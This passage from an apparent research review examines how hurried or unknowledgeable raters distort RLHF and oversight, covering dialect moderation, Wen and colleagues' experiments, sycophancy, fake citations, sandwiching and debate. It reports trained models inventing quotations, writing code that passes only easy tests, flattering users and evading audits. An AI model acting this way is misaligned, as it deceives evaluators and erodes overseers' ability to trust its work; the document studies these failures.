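If both *k* and *g* are 20%, a single rater would get the post right 36% of the time. A majority vote among five raters would be right only 25% of the time, and among eleven, 17%. Voting makes the result worse because it amplifies whatever most of the pool believes. It helps only when a random rater is right more than half the time, which here requires more than 37.5% of the pool to know the dialect.

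A common way of cleaning data can do similar damage. Ghafouri and colleagues note that developers often remove items on which raters disagree, or give them less weight. If two dialect speakers recognise a threat and three other raters don't, the developers may treat the item as noise and discard the only evidence that something is wrong.

The choice of raters can also change the outcome of a vote substantially. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The consistent raters did not necessarily understand the prompts better, since someone can misread in the same way every time.

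### Misreading an item and disagreeing about it

Two raters may both call a post "safe" for different reasons. One may not realise that a word in it is a slur, while the other knows it is but thinks people should be free to use it. Explaining the word would change only the first rater's mind.

If raters disagree because of their values, a developer might reasonably let a model behave differently for different users, or show it how opinions differ. But either approach would teach the model to treat a mistake as a cultural preference if the disagreement arose because some raters misread the item.

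One way to tell the two apart is to ask raters to paraphrase the item before they rate it:

1. The rater writes down what the author means, whom the text is about and whether the author is serious.
2. The author, or someone else who knows the dialect well, checks the paraphrase without seeing the rating.
3. Raters who got the meaning wrong receive a correct explanation and rate the item again.

Suppose 100 people rate the post with the hidden threat:

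| | Called it unsafe | Called it safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct paraphrase | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Wrong paraphrase | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 31 | 69 | 100 |

A simple majority of the raters call the post safe, but 80% of those who understood it call it unsafe. The six who understood it and call it safe disagree with the others about something other than its meaning. If 50 of the 63 who misread the post change their answer after the explanation, misreading accounts for most of the original "safe" votes. The other 13 may hold different values, although some may be reluctant to change their answer.

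In the Burmese case, a reviewer who paraphrased *ta-yote* as "Chinese people" would have misread the post. Another might have paraphrased it correctly as "the Chinese government" but still wanted the post removed, for fear that it would stir up hostility after reports of attacks on Chinese people in Myanmar. A third might have understood the post and removed it because the default rule seemed to require it. The third case would be detectable only if the reviewer also said which rule they were applying and what they took it to mean.

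The test can't fit into a 25-second decision, and it needs at least one person who knows the dialect. Writing a paraphrase may make raters more careful, so their ratings may differ from the ones they would ordinarily give. A paraphrase can also be literally correct but miss how insulting a word sounds. The test therefore makes more sense for a sample, or for items where groups of raters disagree, than for every item.

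A statistical check for differential item functioning takes less work. It compares people from different groups who rate most items alike. If they diverge on one item, it may mean something different to one of the groups. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest this method along with cognitive interviews, in which raters explain how they understood the question. The statistics can identify items that may be a problem, but finding out what went wrong usually requires the raters' explanations.

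Some ratings are unstable, rather than the result of a misreading or a firm opinion. One PRISM rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Asking raters to score the same reply twice reveals this kind of instability.

### Should items go to raters from the community concerned?

The obvious remedy is to give each item to reviewers from the community that produced it. Elswah recommends that moderators decide only on posts in their own dialect. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform with about three million users a day, does something close to this. People from Rwanda, for instance, review posts from Rwanda. Digital rights activists praised the results in interviews with the Center for Democracy & Technology, but the method is expensive because it relies heavily on human moderators.

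Meta has tried something similar on a larger scale. In November 2024 it launched a system that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and sends the post to moderators likely to understand it, according to Meta (2025). Meta expects fewer errors but published no accuracy figures with this claim. Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater, in *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Inter-annotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, point to two obstacles: software has difficulty identifying dialects, and native speakers of some dialects may be scarce.

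Even where such raters are available, they may disagree. Cultural zone explained only about 5% of the remaining variation between raters, so most of the differences were between people in the same zone. The zones are also crude, since "Latin America" includes both Guatemala and the Philippines. One or two raters can't represent a whole country. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a set of country-specific safety tests for AI models, used two annotators per country, who worked independently. If a quarter of a country's people would object to an item, there is a 56% chance that neither of two randomly chosen annotators would.

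Belonging to a community also doesn't guarantee knowledge of it. In Abu Farha and Magdy's study, Maghrebi speakers identified their own dialect only 42% of the time, though this figure comes from just 43 labels. An older Kenyan may speak perfect Kiswahili but not know the latest Sheng, a fast-changing variety popular with young people. Records of identity can be wrong too. Saakyan and colleagues prefer country of birth to nationality, partly because people with several nationalities may report whichever earns them the most on a crowdwork site. A short comprehension test on the kind of text being rated would be better evidence of a rater's knowledge than nationality.

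Some raters have a stake in the outcome, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Tamil speakers from oppressed castes told Elswah and colleagues that platforms left up well-known slurs against them. A moderator from a dominant caste might understand such a slur perfectly and still see nothing wrong with it. Local rules can also lead moderators who know the culture to make harmful decisions. According to Elswah, a woman in short sleeves was unacceptable under TikTok's rules for a group of countries including Sudan, Yemen and the Gulf states. A local moderator who applied that rule accurately would silence a woman who was challenging it.

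Using outsiders to avoid this conflict of interest would bring back the original problem. A better arrangement is for people from the community to explain what a post means, and for a wider group to then apply a published rule to decide whether it should stay up. The Oversight Board did roughly this in the Burmese case, where translators explained the sentence and a panel made the decision. A translator with a stake in the outcome can still slant the explanation, so it helps to ask more than one, preferably in different circumstances, such as one inside Myanmar and one abroad.

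## What does a model learn from raters who are short of time?

A rater who knows the subject and the language can still approve a wrong answer if there is no time to check it. A Guardian article reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) describes a woman who rates answers from Google's Gemini models. Her time limit for each task was 30 minutes at first and 15 after six months. She had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more, within those 15 minutes. For Bard, Gemini's predecessor, Google sometimes told raters to rely on what they already knew or a quick web search. Its guidelines, quoted in Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, included the instruction "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One of Google's training examples concerned the dose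 of a blood-pressure drug.

### Three scores for the same answer

Suppose a model has to write a program that adds the two largest numbers in a list, but writes one that adds the last two. A hurried rater tries the program on the list 1, 2 and then on 1, 2, 3. It gives 3 and 5, which are both right, so the rater approves it. The program now has three scores:

- **Correctness:** 0, because for the list 9, 1, 2 it gives 3 instead of 11.
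- **The rater's verdict:** 1, because it passed both tests.
- **The reward model's score:** close to 1, if the reward model has learned what such raters approve.

Training can make the gap between the first score and the third much more harmful than it was in the ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out the usual objective, which is to raise the reward while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. Let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the original model gives answer *y*, *r*(*y*) the reward model's score, and *β* the strength of the limit. The best trade-off then makes the new probability of each answer proportional to

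π₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*).

In the earlier example, 70% of hurried raters preferred a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one. The reward model therefore scores the wrong answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3). If the original model gave the two answers equally often, the odds of the wrong one after training are (0.7/0.3)^(1/*β*) to 1. With *β* = 1, that is 7 to 3, the same as the split among raters. With *β* = 0.5 it is about 5 to 1, and with *β* = 0.2 about 69 to 1. A loose limit (a small *β*) can therefore turn a moderate preference among raters into a model that gives the wrong answer almost every time.

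### Wen and colleagues' experiment

In 2024 Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens with real evaluators. They used two models with about 7 billion parameters each, which was small even then. Llama 2 did the reading task described earlier, arguing for one of two answers. Deepseek-Coder wrote programs for APPS, a set of coding problems with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

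For each task, people judged the outputs of the model before and after RLHF on 250 questions. The 35 readers had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had 10 minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Nobody knew which version of the model had produced an output, and nobody judged the same question twice. Participants earned more money for correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, but dropped those who did badly, were careless or cheated in a practice round.

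The evaluators were therefore short of time, not of knowledge.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' overall error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

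Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a fall of 1.8 points under the general reward. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

For the general reward, the increase in errors came entirely from wrong acceptances. Approval minus correctness equals the share of all outputs that evaluators wrongly accepted minus the share they wrongly rejected, and this difference grew by 11.2 points. The overall error rate is the sum of the same two shares, and it grew by 7.4 points. Wrong acceptances therefore rose by 9.3 points, while wrong rejections fell by 1.9. Evaluators became more willing to approve outputs, and most of the extra approvals went to wrong answers.

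Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. Evaluators didn't try less hard either. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness and had people judge their outputs on 160 of the same questions. Correctness went up, and wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often than those from models trained with the imperfect rewards. This is good evidence that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

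We can't tell from the experiment how much the time limit mattered, because every evaluator had one. Pang and colleagues found when they built the question set that readers without a limit do well on these questions, but those readers were not shown a persuasive argument for the wrong answer.

The hurried evaluators, including the readers given three minutes, only tested the finished models, so the models didn't learn from them. The task-specific reward model imitated people from an earlier study who had no time limit, and the general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. Only the programming reward was modelled on how the study's own evaluators worked.

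### Programs that pass the easy tests

In a pilot by Wen and colleagues, programmers judging code wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs. So the researchers set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the problem's two simplest tests, and 0 otherwise. They defined the simplest tests as those that the most programs from the original model had passed.

This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts, so two easy tests were a better predictor of a programmer's approval than whether the program worked.

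Training on the rule had the following effect:

1. The model tried out programs, and those that passed two easy tests earned the reward, whatever they did on the other tests.
2. The model produced more programs of that kind.
3. Evaluators later wrote three to five easy tests of their own, which the model had never seen. Some wrong programs passed them all.
4. The evaluators approved those programs.

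In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the problem's tests but every test the evaluator wrote. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the problem's tests but failed the evaluator's first one. If evaluators' tests had been a random sample of the problem's tests, a program with a 26.8% pass rate would pass three in a row only about 2% of the time. The evaluators' tests were evidently much easier than average, and similar enough to one another for a model to learn what to expect.

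The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that a reader can check separately) and more tangled loops and conditions. When evaluators couldn't follow the logic, they relied on their tests even more. The wrong programs also contained fewer of the slips that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list, so evaluators had fewer warnings that something was wrong.

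### Better arguments for wrong answers

Something similar happened in the reading task. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had flaws that showed they were wrong. One began by defending answer A and ended by defending B, and a reader noticed. After training, the arguments defended one answer throughout.

Both versions made up evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing, while the original model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. Asked about the effect of moving money to open-access journals, the trained model made up a quotation full of statistics about gains to the British, American and Australian economies. The evaluator agreed with the wrong answer and mentioned the statistics as a reason. In other cases the model picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even a reader who looked them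 up. Some of its arguments contained a subtle mistake about cause and effect, while the original model's mistakes had been obvious.

Readers should want a consistent argument with evidence, and it is a reasonable proxy for correctness as long as right answers come with better arguments than wrong ones.

### What could the reward models see?

The reading results have a serious weakness. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll read the code and found that neither reward model saw the passage during this training. Each saw only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage.

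The model in training didn't see much more, because the code cut each passage to at most 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o assess the shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% did not contain enough to answer the question. A model given such a passage can do little except guess and then defend the guess. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code themselves, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

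Readers of the 2024 paper could hardly have noticed that the task-specific reward model was not given the passage. The appendix leaves the passage out of its list of that model's inputs, but it also leaves it out of the list for the answering model, which did get a fragment.

Chandna and colleagues report the first author's explanation that the human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the full passage either, but they object that those judges had other information to go on. Wen and colleagues have also replied that they left the passage out of the task-specific reward to simulate people who have no time to check a long text. This defence has some merit, since a rater can't read 5,000 tokens in three minutes. But that rater can still search for a keyword or check whether a quotation exists, so inventing quotations carries some risk. A reward model without the passage can't make those checks.

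Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. Then they supplied full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell. So the missing text explains why the original model couldn't improve, but perhaps not why it got slightly worse.

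The critics reran only one of the three settings and used no human evaluators. Their model was right more often, but nobody knows whether its remaining wrong answers would have fooled people more or less. Still, the original reading results now look like poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would normally make sure that the reward model can see the material, though they remain decent evidence that well-argued wrong answers fool people who have three minutes to check them.

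The programming result holds up better. The training code cut off about 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But this reward came from running the programs, so it did contain information about correctness. A model can also learn to pass easy tests and fail hard ones even when its instructions are complete. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat this training.

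### Confident wording hides errors

Earlier work had found that raters judge answers by their tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) added hidden instructions that made models write more or less assertively. Crowdworkers marked the errors they found, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

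| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers reported an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious text, but less than a tenth as many in assertive text. The researchers were not independent judges, and their own three figures are rough because they checked only about 60 answers of each kind. Still, the contrast is too large for these limitations to explain.

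The study varied the tone of the answers but not the raters' time or knowledge. Crowdworkers were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked, and their median pay was above £13 an hour. This implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair, so few can have looked up much.

Hosking and colleagues also tested complicated language, which made no significant difference to how many factual errors crowdworkers reported. But first impressions seem to have influenced their ratings. When an answer had been written for a different question, crowdworkers marked it down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, although its facts were no worse.

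When a separate group gave each answer a single overall score, refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68. A reward model trained on such scores would probably learn to favour confidence. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models at the same level of perceived quality, but the models differed in too many other ways for this to prove much.

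### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The clearest case in a large commercial model is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

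Before the launch, a small group of users had tried the update and liked it, while some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' feedback and later said this was the wrong decision. A thumbs-up takes almost no time, and people give it to an answer they like, usually without checking whether it is right. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, and believes that together the changes weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. It is therefore unclear from this case how much harm the thumbs-up ratings did on their own.

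*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured both how pleasing and how misleading a model's responses were. After RLHF, more than 80% of them got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a test set about selling products, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering" (using true statements to give a false impression).

Invented references are a particularly good test because a rater can't tell them from real ones without looking them up. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. He compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further, including on preferences. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% in the base models and 56.7% in the trained versions. Asking for sources made the trained versions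 invent many more, but had no such effect on the base models overall.

Naboulsi then built a simple judge that used only surface features of the citations and did not check whether the works existed. It ranked the trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A rater with no time to look anything up might favor those answers for the same reason.

This fits the idea that ratings taught the models to invent sources, but Naboulsi is right to call that idea unproven. Models that have learned to follow instructions will also supply citations more often when asked. He had predicted that training would increase invention most where it was most tempting, but it didn't. His automatic checker also failed to find some real works, so the true rates of invention may be lower. A proper test would change only the reward during training.

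Naboulsi also describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2026) on a model of the size that leading companies use. They trained it on 80 tasks chosen because a model could cheat on them. In 27% of episodes, the model's written reasoning showed signs that it was trying to please the grader. Yet the model looked as well behaved on the usual automated audit as it had before the training. Because the tasks were chosen this way, the 27% figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

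### Why developers may not notice

Developers often check a reward model by its accuracy on pairs, which is how often it gives the higher score to the answer raters preferred. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested this measure by taking some pairs at random and swapping which answer was labeled as preferred before training. Swapping the labels on 10% of pairs lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points.

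Swapping some of the labels can narrow the gap between a reward model's scores for two answers without changing which one scores higher. If 90% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the model should score A higher than B by ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. If 30% of the labels are swapped, only 66% favour A (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). A's lead shrinks to 0.66, but A is still ahead, so the pair still counts as correct. In Wu's experiment, swapping 16% of the labels halved the average lead for a small reward model, and swapping 33% halved it for a larger one.

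As the labels got worse, the reward models relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half were swapped, which left no information in the labels. Wu then used each reward model to choose the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random ones, although their scores kept rising as the model had more answers to choose from.

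Mistakes in the same direction are even harder to notice than random swaps. If most hurried raters prefer fluent wrong answers, a reward model that learns this preference will appear very accurate when a developer tests it on more verdicts from the same raters.

Asking raters to explain themselves may not help much. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers, and sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed 91% of the 200 switches, and many gave reasons for the wrong answer. One person praised a switched answer as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet. (Wu varied neither the raters' time nor their knowledge.)

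Looking inside the model hasn't solved the problem either. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had been almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing on programs from the model they had trained.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes a reward model that allows for unreliable raters. It changes the formula for paired comparisons to reflect how closely a rater's choice is likely to match what that person would really want. In a test with unreliable ratings, this reward model gave more weight to factual accuracy. The method depends on knowing when a rater is likely to be wrong.

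A small number of known answers may also help a lot. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the judge was a language model. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model in training had learned how to get a "yes" for wrong solutions. Including the true answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

Nobody seems to have tried this with hurried human raters, but it wouldn't take much work to test. Wen and colleagues trained on 8,525 reading questions. A careful reader could get through one percent of them, about 85, in roughly 21 hours at 15 minutes per passage.

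## Do more time, web searches or a model's help make up for missing knowledge?

Given more time, a hurried reader can check the answer against the passage. Someone who has never studied surgery can't check a surgical claim that way, but can search the web or ask an AI model. Researchers have tested how much each of these helps.

### Twenty minutes with a search engine

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked ten people 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two answers, and experts had verified which was right. The researchers had written or reworded the questions so that nobody could find the answer by pasting the question into a search engine. Participants could research each question online for about 20 minutes but could not use AI.

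On average they got 73% right. In a separate experiment on the same four subjects, people with no help at all got 55%, barely better than guessing. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and tosses a coin for the rest. Their accuracy is then

*k* + (1 − *k*)/2,

so 55% means knowing 10% of the answers and 73% means knowing 46%. By this rough measure, searching settled about 40% of the questions that people couldn't answer unaided and left the other 60% open.

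Individual scores varied widely around the average. Two of the ten people got about 90% and 88% right, while two others got 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a precise average, and the participants in the two experiments came from different websites. Still, some people seem to be much better than others at researching a subject they don't know.

It is less clear whether more time would have helped. In a larger experiment by the same researchers, some participants could go over 20 minutes and earned $15 for each right answer, but few took longer. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on eight sets of tasks and found that large increases in the time people took did not consistently come with better accuracy. Neither study randomly assigned people different time limits, so this is only weak evidence that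 extra time does not help.

### Sandwiching

To test whether a model's help makes up for missing knowledge, researchers need a task where they know the right answers but the participants don't. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe a design for this called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The model's ability lies between that of the participants and that of experts:

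1. Researchers choose a task that the model can do better than most people but worse than an expert.
2. Non-experts use the model and try to get reliable results from it. They can't ask experts or read anything experts have written.
3. When the non-experts think they have succeeded, experts check the results.
4. If the results are poor, the researchers change the method and try again.

In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice out of a language model without consulting a doctor or the medical literature. A method that works reliably before experts have checked it might also work on a system that knows more than any expert.

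Bowman and colleagues tried a simpler version, in which people chatted with a model and an answer key replaced the experts. One task used exam questions from MMLU, a collection of tests ranging from school to professional level. The other used Pang and colleagues' reading questions with a five-minute limit, too short to read the story. So participants mostly lacked knowledge in the first task and time in the second.

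Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. Every question had four options, so guessing would get about 25% right.

| | Exam questions | Reading in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
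| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or careful readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model did much better in each task than either the model or people alone. But these figures leave out one of the five participants in each group. The two excluded participants had scored 84% and 89% without help, so they didn't lack the skills the experiment was about. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which real overseers don't, and this let them learn when to trust the model. They seem to have learned little this way, though, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves.

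The help also made people overconfident. On 84 of the exam questions, the weighted vote reached 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, but only 81% of those answers were right. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible false claims because they didn't know enough to doubt them.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Participants said they had cross-examined the model, for instance by asking about each option separately and looking for inconsistencies. In *Confirmation Bias*, the later conference version of their study, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went through the transcripts and suggested a simpler explanation for the exam results. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the others.

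On the exam questions, people whose final answer was right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those whose final answer was wrong. People were most often right when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

This evidence is suggestive at best, because people naturally talk longer about questions they find hard. A calculation makes the explanation more convincing. If people know a share *k* of the answers and guess among four options on the rest, an unaided score of 57.2% implies that *k* is about 43%. If they instead accept the answer of a model that is right with probability *m*, their accuracy is

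*k* + (1 − *k*)*m*.

With *m* at 57.2%, the model's score when asked directly, this comes to 75.6%, close to the actual figure of 75.4%. The match is partly luck, since the model probably did worse than usual on the questions people didn't know. But it shows that people could have got this result without spotting any mistakes in subjects they knew nothing about.

The strategy also becomes less useful as models improve. Its advantage over the model alone is *k*(1 − *m*), which is 18 points here but only 2 points for a model that is right 95% of the time. Even a 2-point gain depends on the better model still making mistakes that ordinary people would recognise.

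None of this explains the reading results, because nobody could know the answers to questions about a story they hadn't read. In the reading task, participants asked the model for quotations and searched the story to confirm them. The model saved them time, and they could check its claims against a text they understood, whereas in the exam task they often had nothing to check them against.

### Two experiments with a model that was usually right

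Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments using questions that few participants would be able to answer without help. Both experiments varied the kind of help people received, but not their time or knowledge.

In the first, 192 people each answered four questions, one on each of the subjects listed above. They gave an initial guess, chatted with GPT-3.5 and answered again, typically spending about seven minutes on a question. They couldn't use the web. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model's own answers were right on exactly three of the four, and told participants only that the model was right most of the time but not always.

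After the chat, people were right 71% of the time, up from 55% initially. That was still significantly worse than the 75% they would have got by copying the model's answer every time.

Each person had one question on which the model's own answer was wrong, so there were 192 such cases. People got 72 of them right, or about 38%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. They must have been right on about 82% of the other 576 questions. In 20 of the 72 cases they got right, the model had supported the right answer during the chat. In 40 others, people had drawn contradictory statements from the model, pieced together useful information, or both. Looking for contradictions may stop working as models improve, since Wen and colleagues found that training made a model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent.

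### Why arguments for both answers helped only when the model was wrong

Half of the 192 people could also read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer, before the chat began. This group was more accurate than the other when the model's own answer was wrong. Overall, though, it scored 73% and the other group 69%, and the researchers found no significant benefit.

A person who reads only the case for answer A has little reason to consider B, unless they also see an argument for B. People who saw both arguments moved less towards the model's answer. On average, the chat multiplied the odds they gave that answer by about 2.9, compared with about 5 for people who had not seen the arguments. Relying less on the model helps when it is wrong but can hurt when it is right, and here it was right three times as often as it was wrong.

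Debate had both effects in a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, which used weak AI models as judges. Recchia and colleagues found the benefit but no matching loss, so the method may have helped overall, but by too little for such a small experiment to show. The model had got only a quarter of the questions wrong, so a 16-point improvement on those would raise overall accuracy by just 4 points, which is the difference between the two groups. The researchers also had not planned the comparison on wrong answers in advance, so it needs repeating.

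### More research, more confidence in wrong answers

The second experiment gave people much better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on the same subjects:

1. They said how likely they thought each answer was.
2. They read an answer with reasons from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions, and gave their probabilities again.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI.
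4. They gave their final probabilities.

Half of them also received six questions, written by the same model, that they could look into to check its answer.

This extra guidance didn't help. People who received it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, while the ten who had only a search engine got 73%. So people who read GPT-4's answer and then spent 20 minutes checking it did no better than people who had never seen the answer, and no better than GPT-4 alone. Experts later reviewed the guidance for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

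Most worryingly, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. A related problem is automation bias, in which people assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer said there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

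That reasoning makes some sense. Suppose people start out 75% confident in the model's answers, and research turns up a contradiction for 30% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Someone who finds no contradiction should become about 80% confident, while someone who finds one should drop to 33%. Averaged over all the wrong answers, confidence should fall from 75% to about 66%. In the experiment it rose, so people were either missing contradictory evidence or giving too much weight to evidence that agreed with the model.

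Confirmation bias would explain this, but so would misleading sources. GPT-4 may get a question wrong because the obvious web pages point to the wrong answer, and those pages would mislead a beginner too. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having some people research the question before seeing the model's answer, and recording how their confidence changes.

The research had some value, because confidence rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. But confidence in wrong answers rose even among the 39 people who could earn $15 for each correct answer.

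### Debate between models

One remedy for an adviser that misleads people is to add an opponent. In AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it against an equally capable opponent.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can often ask it questions. In most of these experiments, the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises studies from 2023 and 2024 in which judges did worse with such a consultant than with a debate. Many of the human judges' mistakes came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence.

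Debate has worked best when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In several experiments, the debaters could read one of Pang and colleagues' stories but the judge could not. If one debater describes a scene misleadingly, the other can quote the lines that show this, and the judge needs only ordinary reading skills to understand them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that this advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage too, so part of the benefit may come from finding evidence rather than better checking.

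This matters for judges outside their field, who often have all the information but can't interpret it. For example, two models arguing about a drug dose might each cite a different trial. They can give a layperson any fact in the trial reports, but the layperson may still not know which trial applies to a patient with kidney disease.

#### Results with human judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream views on the disease and half held sceptical ones. GPT-4o argued from sources the researchers supplied, and each session took about 11 minutes. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but changed little with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

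When people began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 49.3% kept it. When they began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 74.7% switched. So people could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but bad advice still often misled them.

The comparison depends heavily on how often the consultant is wrong. From the published figures, people were right in about 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of those with an incorrect one. If *p* is the share of sessions in which the consultant is correct, overall accuracy is roughly

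0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*).

This reaches debate's 70.1% when *p* is about 70%, so a consultant that was right more often would have beaten debate on average if people had responded to the advice in the same way. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend a harder comparison called open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it would give itself. They knew of no published test in which any method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model of the time.

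*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing missing knowledge. Its debates covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft, and the debaters had no secret text. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. Accuracy started so low partly because the researchers had made sure that about half of the people held a false belief about the subject.

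The improvement is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss. Going by the percentages, about 92 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies. With groups that small, the nine-point gap between their final scores could be due to chance. The debate group had also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Combining several people's verdicts and giving more weight to the confident ones raised accuracy after a debate to 65.3%.

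#### Results with AI judges

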